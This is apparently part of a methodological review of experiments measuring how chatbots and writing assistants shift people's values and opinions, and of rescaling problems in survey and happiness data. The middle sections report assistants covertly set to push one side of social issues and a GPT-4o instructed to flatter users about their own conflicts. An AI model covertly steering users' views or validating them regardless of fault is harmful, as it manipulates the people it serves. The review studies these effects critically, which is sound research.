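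They checked this on a separate group of 100 people, who answered all 57 items without talking to a chatbot. Scores on each form correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores on the full questionnaire. These correlations are inflated because each form is a third of the full questionnaire and so partly correlates with itself. The average correlation between two different forms was 0.79. An equivalence test also showed that the forms' averages differed by less than 0.5 points.

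But 0.5 points is more than the conversations' effect on personal focus. The largest difference between two forms was 0.37 points, for both openness to change and self-enhancement, which make up the personal side of the score. If everyone had answered one form before the conversation and a different one after it, the switch could have produced a shift about as large as the one the researchers found.

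They avoided this by counterbalancing. They assigned people to six sequences, so that each form and each dilemma appeared in every round, and used the same mix of sequences in all four groups. If form B gives self-enhancement scores 0.37 points higher than form A, it raises the second-round average equally in the chat groups and the control group, because about a third of the people in each group answered form B in that round. The difference between the chat and control groups therefore stays the same. The statistical model also included the form, the dilemma and the sequence as covariates, which removes the average effect of each and makes the comparison more precise.

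The equivalence test therefore matters less than it seems, and one form producing higher scores than the other can't explain the result. But counterbalancing can't remove the problem if a conversation affects answers to the two forms differently. The covariate corrects for the difference between forms only if form B scores are higher than form A scores by the same amount in every group. If form B has an item about wealth that people read differently after discussing a better-paid job, the difference between forms would be larger in the chat groups. The check with 100 people could not have revealed this because none of them had a conversation first.

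### No test of invariance between the groups

The paper's appendices cover the reliability of the forms, how balanced the groups were at the start, and several ways of measuring how much people differed from each other. They contain no test of whether the items worked the same way for people who had talked to a chatbot and people who had not. The claim that priorities shifted therefore depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the conversations affected answers only by changing people's values.

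Such a test would have been weak here. In the second round, only about 17 people in each group answered any one form, and each form had a single item for each narrow value. Even with the three chat groups combined, the test would have compared about 50 people with 17. Without the test, we don't know whether the items worked differently.

The self-enhancement score on each form averages three items, one about achievement, one about power over people and one about control of resources. Only a third of the participants answered each form. For a single badly affected item on one form to cause the whole rise of about 0.55, answers to it would have to be higher by 0.55 × 3 × 3, or nearly five points, which is the full range of a six-point scale. The parallel forms are a safeguard in this respect, because an effect that appears across three sets of wordings is unlikely to come from one phrase.

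Using different forms of the questionnaire does not protect against an effect on a whole theme. Every form asks about success, money and influence in some way, so a conversation that made people interpret all such items differently could raise the scores on every form.

Rahman and colleagues argue that a few salient items did not drive the result. One of their reasons is that the four centred scores shifted together around Schwartz's circle of values, as though the whole profile had rotated. A rotation fits at least 99 per cent of the average change in each chat group. This is some evidence of an orderly shift, but each score already averages several items, so the analysis can't show which items moved. Centring also lowers the other scores whenever one rises, which creates part of the pattern.

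Twelve participants may not have read the items closely. Their centred profiles were exactly zero in at least one round, most likely because they gave every item the same rating. The main analysis included them, which probably made the effect look slightly smaller, since someone who rates everything the same can't show a shift in priorities.

### What can change for six minutes

Even if the questionnaire worked perfectly, it is unclear what changed. People may have cared more about success and influence for a few minutes. They may instead have cared as much as before, but the conversation had brought these values to mind. Or the conversation may have affected how they read the questionnaire, so that they answered partly about the dilemma instead of themselves.

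The first explanation fits badly with Schwartz's definition of values as goals that hold across situations. Rahman and colleagues don't claim that values in this sense changed. They distinguish a person's enduring hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgment, and say that the conversations shifted these priorities.

Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, similarly distinguish how easily a value comes to mind from how important it is to someone. A cue can bring to mind a value that a person doesn't usually consider important, and she will probably rate it higher than she otherwise would if researchers question her immediately. A rating taken straight after a conversation therefore can't show whether the value became more important to her or only came to mind more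 easily.

The review includes a 2019 experiment in which Shengquan Ye and Ting Kin Ng showed 179 students in China ten pictures associated with either Western or Chinese culture. The Western pictures raised ratings of personal-focus values by 0.40 standard deviations, about as much as the chatbots did, and the Chinese pictures raised ratings of social-focus values by 0.43. There was no neutral condition, so some of each rise might come from answering the questionnaire twice, but this can't easily explain why the two sets of pictures shifted ratings in opposite directions. The pictures probably reminded students of values they already held rather than giving them new ones.

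In the measurement equation, reminders of this kind would normally be part of the error term. But when a whole group has just had similar conversations, its members' errors tend to be in the same direction, so the group's average changes even though their enduring values have not.

The third explanation is harder to exclude than it may appear, because Schwartz's questionnaires deliberately leave out context. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) notes that people's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones, and that researchers can measure these situational priorities by changing the instructions. If the instructions name no situation, respondents may supply one. Someone who has just spent ten minutes advising another person on whether to take a better job may compare a portrait of an ambitious person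 with herself as an adviser, or with the person she advised, instead of with her usual self.

She may also have inferred her values from what she had just written. If she told the young man to follow his own ambitions, she might conclude that she values ambition. Rahman and colleagues did not score which option people recommended, so they can't say whether the shift was larger among those who recommended putting oneself first, or whether talking to a chatbot made people more likely to give that advice. They still have the texts, and other researchers could rate which option each one recommends without knowing who had used a chatbot.

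The effect faded quickly, which counts against a lasting change but fits any of the three explanations. It might not have faded by itself, because the third round gave everyone a new dilemma, which may have taken their minds off the old one. If half the participants had spent six minutes on an unrelated puzzle and then answered another form, the researchers could have seen whether the shift disappeared with time or with the change of subject.

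To tell whether the chatbot activated people's values or changed how they interpreted the questionnaire, researchers would need an outcome that does not mention values. They could give people a small bonus and ask how much of it they want to donate to charity. People should keep more if their self-enhancement values are active, but a new reading of the questionnaire should not affect how much they donate. An open question about what people had in mind when they rated the items would also help.

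Activated priorities are the more likely explanation, because similar cues readily produce similar shifts, but the data do not rule out the third explanation. The result also fits Norbert Schwarz's view that people construct judgments from what comes to mind.

### The conversation or the extra minutes

The control group read about the same dilemma under the same "thinking partner" label, so neither the dilemma nor the presence of AI text can explain the difference. But the chat groups also spent longer on the second round, 12.4 to 13.7 minutes compared with 9.1 in the control group, with a median gap of 3.7 minutes. They spent some of this time typing their own thoughts, which the control group could not do.

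Thinking about a subject can change people's ratings without any AI. Russo and colleagues describe three experiments from 1998 in which Gregory Maio and James Olson had British students write down why they considered self-transcendence values important or unimportant. This led the students to rate those values as more important. The task concerned the opposite side of Schwartz's circle, but it shows that a few minutes of reflection can be enough to change ratings. In the chatbot experiment, people who thought longer about the dilemma may have become more sympathetic to the wishes of the person who wrote it, and so to personal interests in general.

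Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of the time it took. They found that people who received more words from the chatbot did not shift more, but word count is a poor measure of time spent thinking. A better control group would make notes on the dilemma for as long as the others chatted. Another group could discuss it with a person.

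These groups would also help explain the direction of the shift. All three chatbots moved people towards personal focus, and Rahman and colleagues think this most plausibly reflects the models' own leanings. They cite earlier studies in which commercial models expressed priorities typical of Western, educated and wealthy societies. Their explanation depends on the chatbots having given more attention to the personal side of the dilemmas, but the paper does not report whether they did. If the replies were evenly balanced and people still shifted, the cause would more probably be the task or how people think when someone asks them questions.

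### Traces in the written advice

The advice texts are the best evidence that people carried something from the conversation into the next few minutes. Rahman and colleagues calculated the share of distinct content words in each text that had also appeared in the chatbot's messages. Because two texts about the same dilemma will share some words, the researchers subtracted the overlap with another participant's conversation with the same model about that dilemma. The overlap with a participant's own conversation was 5 to 7 percentage points higher. The texts were also closer in meaning to the participant's own conversation, according to a language model that represents texts as points in space. Little of this was copying, since the longest shared sequence averaged about one and a half content words.

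The direction of influence is less certain. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user types. Someone who was already thinking about the young man's mother may have mentioned her to the chatbot, received a reply about her, and then written about her in the advice. The advice would match the writer's own conversation better than another person's, even though the chatbot didn't supply the idea. Comparing the writer with someone else who used the same model doesn't rule this out, because the other person asked different questions.

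Either way, people still had the subject of the conversation in mind when they wrote their advice, and they answered the questionnaire immediately afterwards. This supports both the idea that the conversation activated values they already held and the idea that it affected how they read the questionnaire. But people whose advice overlapped more with their own chatbot's messages did not show reliably larger shifts in personal focus. People's opinions of the chatbot did not reliably predict the shift either.

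The conversations also didn't make people's advice more alike. In a two-dimensional map of the texts, the dilemma explained 81 per cent of the variation and the group less than 1 per cent. A study that looked only for growing similarity in what people write would have missed the shift in their ratings. Nobody scored the recommendations, so we don't know whether the shift affected the experiment's one real decision, what to tell a stranger to do.

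### How long deliberate interventions last

Other researchers have changed value ratings on purpose, and a few checked whether the change lasted. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, mostly with university students. Nearly all of the experiments measured values only once after the intervention, often on the same day. Where the review gives effect sizes, they are mostly small to medium, the same range as the chatbot effects.

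The best evidence of a longer-lasting change comes from a 2014 study in which Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv tried to make Israeli students care more about others. For half an hour, students read about the benefits of helping people, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one of them, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. The control group did similar exercises about personality. Ratings of self-transcendence values rose by 0.53 standard deviations in the first experiment. In another experiment, with 58 students, an effect of 0.43 standard deviations remained after four weeks.

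In a 2004 experiment, Hirose asked 140 Japanese students to imagine how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. The students' importance ratings rose immediately, but after three months the increase persisted for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues conclude that the evidence mainly concerns temporary change and that long-lasting change remains unclear.

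The Israeli and ChatGPT effects were almost equally large at first, 0.53 and 0.51, but the Israeli effect was still there after four weeks and the ChatGPT effect was gone within minutes, so the size of an immediate shift is a poor guide to how long it will last. The Israeli students spent half an hour on a single value and argued for it in their own words, whereas the Americans chatted for a few minutes about somebody else's problem. The Israeli students also knew what the exercises were about, and some may have given higher ratings to be consistent with their essays, though this is less likely after a month.

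Concern for others may also be unusually easy to strengthen. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* suggests that values people consider very important should be hard to change deliberately, because they are so stable. Benevolence was an exception, since it was no more stable among people who rated it highly than among those who rated it lower. An intervention that strengthens kindness might therefore not strengthen ambition or security.

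According to a model by Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin, which Russo and colleagues use to organise many of these experiments, a value can begin to change when something in a person's surroundings activates it. The effect is usually temporary unless the activation recurs or the person consciously reconsiders her priorities. Many people consult a chatbot every day, and a single session can't test whether that repetition makes the change last. Researchers could ask participants to discuss their own decisions with a chatbot for several months, and measure their values straight after a conversation and on days when they hadn't used it. If ratings rose only straight after conversations, the chatbot would be repeatedly activating the same values without changing them.

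## Writing assistants that favour one side

After talking to a thinking partner, people carried some of its words into advice they wrote themselves. Autocomplete tools contribute more directly, supplying words as a person writes. Researchers can measure the opinion in the finished text or the attitude the writer reports afterwards, and the two can differ a lot.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others used an editor with suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had been given hidden instructions to argue for or against social media. About a second and a half after a writer paused, the editor suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by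 word or ignore and keep typing.

Independent judges then labelled the sentences. Compared with people who wrote unaided, those who used the favourable assistant had about twice the odds of arguing that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. On a scale from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), the texts moved by about 0.29 points, or 0.5 standard deviations.

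The writers also answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45 per cent said yes, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The favourable assistant moved this answer by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, less than half as much as they moved the texts.

### Sentences the writer did not write

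The text is weak evidence of what the person thinks because the assistant is designed to change it directly, which violates the exclusion restriction. If a woman with no firm opinion accepts one favourable sentence out of five, her post leans in favour of social media even if her opinion hasn't changed.

On average, the assistant wrote 11.5 per cent of people's sentences entirely and about 25 per cent jointly with them. In a sample, judges found that 86 per cent of the sentences written entirely by the assistant supported the intended side, as did 62 per cent of those the writer began and the assistant finished. If the accepted text was about this one-sided and replaced sentences like the control group's, it would account for most of the 0.29-point shift even if nobody changed their mind. This rough calculation probably overstates the assistant's share of the shift, since people tend to accept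 sentences close to what they would have written anyway.

An assistant can distort a text even when it hasn't been told to take sides. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed only 23 per cent of these versions, mostly slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases. But other people who read both versions without knowing their origin rated the writers of the AI versions as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident.

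Writers generally disliked seeming more extreme, so their approval of a text doesn't show that it represents them accurately. However, Röttger and colleagues compared two texts with each other and didn't compare either with the writer's actual attitude. Some people may hold stronger opinions than they manage to put into words, and about half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better.

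### Five more topics

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including four of the five people behind the 2023 study, ran two follow-up experiments and published them in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

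In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and some received autocomplete suggestions, each about 24 words long, from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but received no suggestions. Everyone then answered questions about testing, mixed with questions about unrelated subjects to hide the purpose of the study.

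On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would be ordinary for such a scale, the difference is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, twice the effect on attitudes in 2023. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of assistant users who accepted none of its words.

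The second experiment used GPT-4 and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier. Those who used the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group did not.

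### How writing could change the writer

The text is poor evidence of what its writer thinks, but writing it may change her views. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, and Williams-Ceci mentioned three possible explanations to Dolan.

According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without firm opinions work out what they think from what they do. Someone who has just written three sentences praising testing may conclude that she favours it. If an assistant helped her write them, she would be drawing that conclusion partly from sentences she did not compose.

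People may also want to be consistent. A participant who has written that testing is fair may feel uncomfortable saying she opposes it. She can resolve this by changing her mind or by changing only her answer, and her survey response would be the same either way. The remaining explanation is biased scanning, in which writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind and they are still there when the survey begins. The thinking partner may have affected people's values in a similar way, and this effect could fade as quickly.

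A suggestion can influence what people write even if they don't accept it. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people were more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had raised it, even when the analysis left out accepted text. They also interviewed 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions. One said of the moment a suggestion appeared, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

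People who accept none of the assistant's suggestions are a self-selected group, so comparing them with the whole control group is not a randomised comparison. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true in the later experiments, those who accepted none would have started further from the assistant's position than the control group, which makes it more notable that they ended up closer to it.

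### What the measurements rule out

The three experiments measured attitudes in similar ways, but only one had a proper baseline:

| | 2023 experiment | 2026, testing | 2026, four topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude before writing | Recalled afterwards | Not measured | Measured weeks earlier |
| Main attitude measure | One question | One rating | One rating per topic |
| Follow-up after days or weeks | No | No | No |

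Regression to the mean can't explain the results, because the researchers decided in advance which side the assistant would take, whereas the Hong Kong chatbot chose its direction from each person's first rating. The control group in the four-topic experiment also makes it unlikely that news events or answering the same question twice caused the shift. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though people may have skimmed the list. To separate the effect of writing from that of reading, researchers could have another group watch a replay of somebody else's essay being written, with the same suggestions appearing one by one.

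Participants in these studies are less likely than those in the Hong Kong study to have answered to please the researchers, a tendency that repeated ratings can encourage. Only about 14 per cent of the 2023 participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, and the unrelated questions in the 2026 study made its purpose harder to guess. But participants may still have wanted their answers to be consistent with their essays. A survey a month later, with no visible connection to the writing task, would be a better test.

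With one question per attitude, researchers also can't check whether people interpret the question the same way after using the assistant. After writing about exams that help poor students get noticed, someone may take "standardised testing" to mean those exams rather than the weekly tests she had in mind before. Jakesch and colleagues did ask further questions, including ones about mental health, false information and government regulation of social media companies. Their data are public, so others could test whether these answers moved in the proportions that a single underlying attitude would predict. The regulation question may be the most useful if the assistant's suggestions seldom mentioned that topic. The mental health question is a poor anchor because the critical assistant's suggestions did mention mental health.

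The 2023 study provides another warning about retrospective pretests. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task, because stating an opinion beforehand might have committed them to it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions similar, but the assistant shifted the opinions participants recalled by 0.14 standard deviations. Some participants had apparently come to believe that they had always held their new opinions. Subtracting this "baseline" from the final answers would have removed a good part of a real effect.

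### Warnings and the advice of a flattering chatbot

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants in the four-topic experiment beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately after they had written. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

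Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on a chatbot that flatters. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives, such as having excluded someone, over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also said that this harms relationships and well-being.

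Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and judged whether they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows differences from the group without a label, in standard deviations.

| | AI label | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
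| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The two explicit warnings significantly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, but no label significantly changed how they judged their own conduct, including how sure they were that they had been right.

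The evidence for this gap is weaker than the title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations would matter, and that they would rule one out only if the whole confidence interval was below 0.15. For willingness to repair, the strongest warning's interval ended at 0.09, so they could rule out an improvement of that size. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the two explicit warnings extended to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so these warnings may have helped a little. The estimated effects on this belief were also not much smaller than those on objectivity, and they did not test whether the two differed.

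Even the change in perceptions may partly be a change in how people answered. People who saw a banner saying that the chatbot agrees with users when they are wrong may have simply repeated it when rating the chatbot's objectivity. All four groups talked to the flattering chatbot, so the evidence that flattery affects judgments comes from an earlier experiment, which included a less agreeable version for comparison.

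### Asking people whether an AI influenced them

Asking people directly whether the AI changed their minds may not avoid all these problems. In 2023, about 34 per cent of participants who agreed with the side the assistant favoured said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20 per cent of the others. In the 2026 experiments, most people said the assistant had not influenced them, and about three-quarters called its one-sided suggestions reasonable and balanced.

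Low numbers like these don't prove that people were wrong about themselves. The favourable assistant raised the share who thought social media was good by ten percentage points, which could happen if only one person in ten changed their answer. But the pattern in the 2023 answers is hard to trust, because Jakesch and colleagues used the opinion each person recalled at the end to judge whether their views matched the assistant's. Someone the assistant had persuaded might remember having agreed all along, and so be counted as having agreed from the start.

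A more basic reason to expect poor answers is that, to judge an assistant's influence, writers would have to know what they would have thought without it, and they can't. The people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could reject or delete any suggestion. They did have that control, but the suggestions could still have shaped their ideas. As with the ratings of persuasiveness in the feminism experiment, what people say about an AI is a poor guide to its effect on them. A randomised comparison can reveal an average effect that no participant noticed.

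### Survey answers written by an AI

In the extreme case, a respondent has an AI write her survey answers. Those answers may reveal almost nothing about her values, even if the questions work well for people who write their own.

Estimates of how common this is vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for people who pasted in text from elsewhere. In summer 2025 they ran a five-minute survey about drones on two websites that pay people to take part in research, with about 50 respondents on each. They flagged 8 per cent of respondents on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants in the same year and found that about 9 per cent gave answers they probably hadn't typed themselves.

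Other researchers look for AI agents, programs that fill in the whole survey. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1 per cent of responses from most sources and about 16 per cent from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't examine. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6 and 41 per cent of respondents on seven platforms failed tests for AI, although 2.4 per cent of people tested in person failed them too. The safest conclusion is that the results depend heavily on the platform. Figures from 2025 may be out of date, since Xu and Malkin collected their data before agents that can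 operate a web browser were widely available.

Asking people doesn't work well here either, this time because they may not admit to using an AI, even though they know whether they did. Xu and Malkin flagged five of their 150 Prolific respondents for suspected AI use, but none of the 150 said they had used one, despite a promise that saying so would not affect their pay. More people admit it when the question is less pointed. In an earlier survey described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third of some 800 Prolific users said they had at least sometimes used AI for open-ended survey answers.

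Records of behaviour are more useful. Xu and Malkin looked for people who copied a question and pasted at least ten words of outside text, or who pasted text into every open-ended answer. Odd questions also helped. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 respondents. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but many people then gave useless answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions.

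Determined users can avoid simple checks for AI use. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily recognised simple AI use but did little better than guessing when an agent imitated a particular person throughout a survey. Combining several behavioural clues improved detection. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, Pew Research Center, 2026) found no single method that reliably solves the wider problem of bogus respondents.

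The greatest danger for research on AI and values is that people who use AI a lot may be more likely to let it answer the questionnaire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI answers for 20 per cent of heavy users and 5 per cent of other people, and that it rates helping others one point higher than people do. Heavy users will then seem to value helping others 0.15 points more, even if the two groups have identical values.

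Careless answers could cause a subtler error, because they can look like a change in priorities. The keystroke study found that suspected cheats answered questionnaire scales less consistently, perhaps because they left the writing to an AI and clicked through the rest. If one group contains more of these people, its answers to related items may correlate less strongly, which would weaken the estimated loadings. An analyst using Oort's procedure might then report reprioritisation among people whose priorities had not changed. Researchers could check for this by supervising a random part of each group and comparing their answers with those of people who answered alone.

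## When unchanged answers show unchanged values

In most of the experiments on AI, people's answers changed and it was hard to say why. Unchanged answers can be just as hard to explain, and economists have argued for decades about one example. In 1959 the American researcher Hadley Cantril asked people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The average answer was 6.58. In 2005 it was 6.67, although income per person almost tripled between 1959 and 2008.

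This is an instance of the Easterlin paradox, named after the economist Richard Easterlin. At any one time, richer people report more happiness than poorer people, but a country's average rating often stays flat through decades of growth. Easterlin took the ratings at face value and argued that people's aspirations rise as fast as their incomes, so they end up no happier. Other economists suspect rescaling. They think people did become happier, but that the best life they could imagine improved too, so the same step came to stand for a better life. In the measurement equation, the trait would have risen while the intercept fell.

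Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, call the two explanations "observationally equivalent", because both predict the same ratings.

### Remembered happiness

Prati and Senik then used a second question from the same surveys, which asked where people had stood on the ladder five years earlier. In 1964, Americans rated their present lives at 6.81 and their lives five years before at 5.92. But in 1959, people had rated their lives at 6.58. If the memories were accurate, the scale had become stricter by 0.66 points, the difference between the two ratings for 1959. This comparison is a retrospective pretest for a whole country, with different people in each survey.

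Prati and Senik describe the ladder with two numbers:

reported rating = (happiness − shift) / stretch

Happiness is measured in steps of the 1959 ladder. The shift is how far the bottom of the ladder has moved up since then, and the stretch is how much longer the ladder has become. One extra question can't identify both, so the trend was calculated twice, once allowing only a shift and once allowing only a stretch. With only a shift, estimated happiness in 1964 is the reported 6.81 plus 0.66 for the shift, minus 0.12 for faulty memory, which gives 7.35. That is a rise of 0.77 since 1959, compared with 0.23 in the reported ratings. By 2008, corrected happiness was about twice its 1959 level with a shift and about two and a half times with a stretch.

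The method can also correct ratings downwards. Ukrainians placed themselves as high in 2023, after the Russian invasion, as in 2018. With the correction, their happiness fell by almost two steps. This is probably the most persuasive case for rescaling, because it is hard to believe the war made no difference to their happiness.

The main objection is that people misremember. In an earlier study of more than 60,000 adults in four countries, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik found that people tend to understate their past happiness and overstate how much their lives have improved. They estimated the correction of 0.12 by asking 1,647 Americans to recall a rating they had given two weeks before, and they assume that the average error is the same after five years. To support this assumption, they cite their finding that 557 people in Britain recalled their income bracket equally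 well, on average, after one year and after two. But a belief that life gets better can do little to distort a memory from two weeks ago, and it may distort memories of happiness more than memories of income.

Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 steps and still found that happiness rose. But at 0.6, the ladder would have shifted by little more than one step in half a century, instead of 5.6. By a rough calculation from their results, an average error of 0.74 steps would cancel the whole estimated shift.

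They also found that corrected changes correlated more strongly than ordinary ones with people's direct statements about whether they were more satisfied than a year ago (0.53 to 0.60, against 0.34). This supports the correction less than it seems to, because both the correction and the direct statement depend on what people believe about last year. If a person wrongly thinks her life has improved, both measures will show an improvement.

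Other researchers have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on memory. If people now use a stricter scale, someone who reports a 4 today is happier than someone who reported a 4 in the past, and so has less reason to leave a marriage or a job. The link between reported unhappiness and big decisions should then have weakened, but *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, an online essay, argues that it hasn't. This counts against a shift if unhappiness affects decisions most near the bottom of the ladder. It counts less against a stretch, because when each step covers more happiness than before, a fall of one step could lead to more divorces.

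The working paper *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* proposes a test for stretching. If the scale has stretched, a misfortune that hurts as much as ever should lower people's ratings by fewer steps than it did decades ago. A pure shift would leave the size of that drop unchanged, so this test can't detect one. The dispute remains open, and each attempt to settle it relies on something outside the ratings, such as a memory or a decision, that may itself have changed.

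### Whether the average was level at all

Even if people used the scale in the same way throughout, a level average can depend on how researchers number the answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that two surveys produce these results:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Second survey | 20% | 50% | 30% |

If the answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2.1 both times. If the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is twice as large as the next step, the scores should be 1, 3 and 4, and the average falls from 3.0 to 2.9. If the first step is half as large as the next, the scores should be 1, 2 and 4, and the average rises from 2.3 to 2.4.

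In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) showed that researchers can tell from answers in ordered categories which of two groups is happier on average only under very strong conditions. They tested these conditions in nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected them in all nine. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that even whether the Easterlin paradox exists depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of happiness.

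In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) replied that the important question is which spacings are plausible. In their experiments, people treated the steps of a scale as only mildly unequal. Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated the results of 73 published papers on well-being. About 60 per cent of the estimates could change sign under some spacing that kept the answers in order, but only about 25 per cent could under a plausible one. Estimates with p-values below 0.001 mostly stayed significant under any spacing.

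This is reassuring about large effects, but a small adjustment can turn a change close to zero into a rise or a fall. A median avoids this problem, since the middle person in the example is "pretty happy" in both surveys, but it can miss changes at either end. Kaiser and Lepinteur examined only spacing, so their results don't show whether a 6 means the same today as it did in 1959.

### A shift that no invariance test can find

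The ladder is a single question, whereas a values battery has several items for each trait, and an invariance test compares those items with one another. The test can still miss a stricter standard, because the standard can affect all the items together.

Suppose people judge their ambition by comparing it with a standard, such as the ambition of the people they know:

expected answer to item j = intercept of item j + loading of item j × (trait − standard)

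If the standard rises by c, the answer to each item falls by its loading times c. To an analyst this is a fall in every intercept, in proportion to the loading. If the trait rises by d at the same time, the result is

change in mean answer to item j = loading of item j × (d − c)

The data contain only the difference between d and c. When the two are equal, nothing moves. Here is an example with five items, in which the trait and the standard both rise by 0.5:

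| Item | Loading | Effect of the higher trait | Change in intercept | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | +0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |

The variances and covariances stay the same too, because they don't depend on the intercepts or the trait average. A model with equal loadings, equal intercepts and no change in the trait therefore fits perfectly. The analyst would wrongly report both that the items worked the same way each time and that values were stable.

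Adding items doesn't help, because each new item adds an unknown intercept along with its mean. Five items provide five changes in means, but there are six unknowns, one for each intercept and one for the trait. Adding people only makes the estimate of d − c more precise.

Shifts that aren't exactly proportional can be nearly as hard to find. If a change in how people answer lowered all five answers by 0.4 while the trait rose by 0.5, the means would change by +0.10, 0, −0.10, +0.05 and −0.05. A large study could detect the mismatch, but a small one would probably report no change.

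Oort's procedure and similar methods handle this problem by making assumptions. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) reviews eleven methods and lists what each assumes. The latent-trait methods assume that only a minority of the items shifted. That assumption fails if a month with a chatbot gives people a new standard for ambition in general. To show that values were stable, researchers need evidence from outside the battery that some anchor did not change.

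### Averages that hide other changes

Values can also change without moving the average if people change in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot encourages whatever leaning people already express in conversation, and half the users come to value achievement 0.5 standard deviations more while the other half value it 0.5 less. If the direction of change is unrelated to how much users valued achievement at the start, the variance of the trait rises from 1 to 1.25. A questionnaire's retest correlation that would have been 0.70 then falls to about 0.65.

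An analyst should therefore compare users and non-users on the spread and retest correlations of their answers, as well as the averages. She would need about 1,850 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a retest correlation of 0.65 from one of 0.70.

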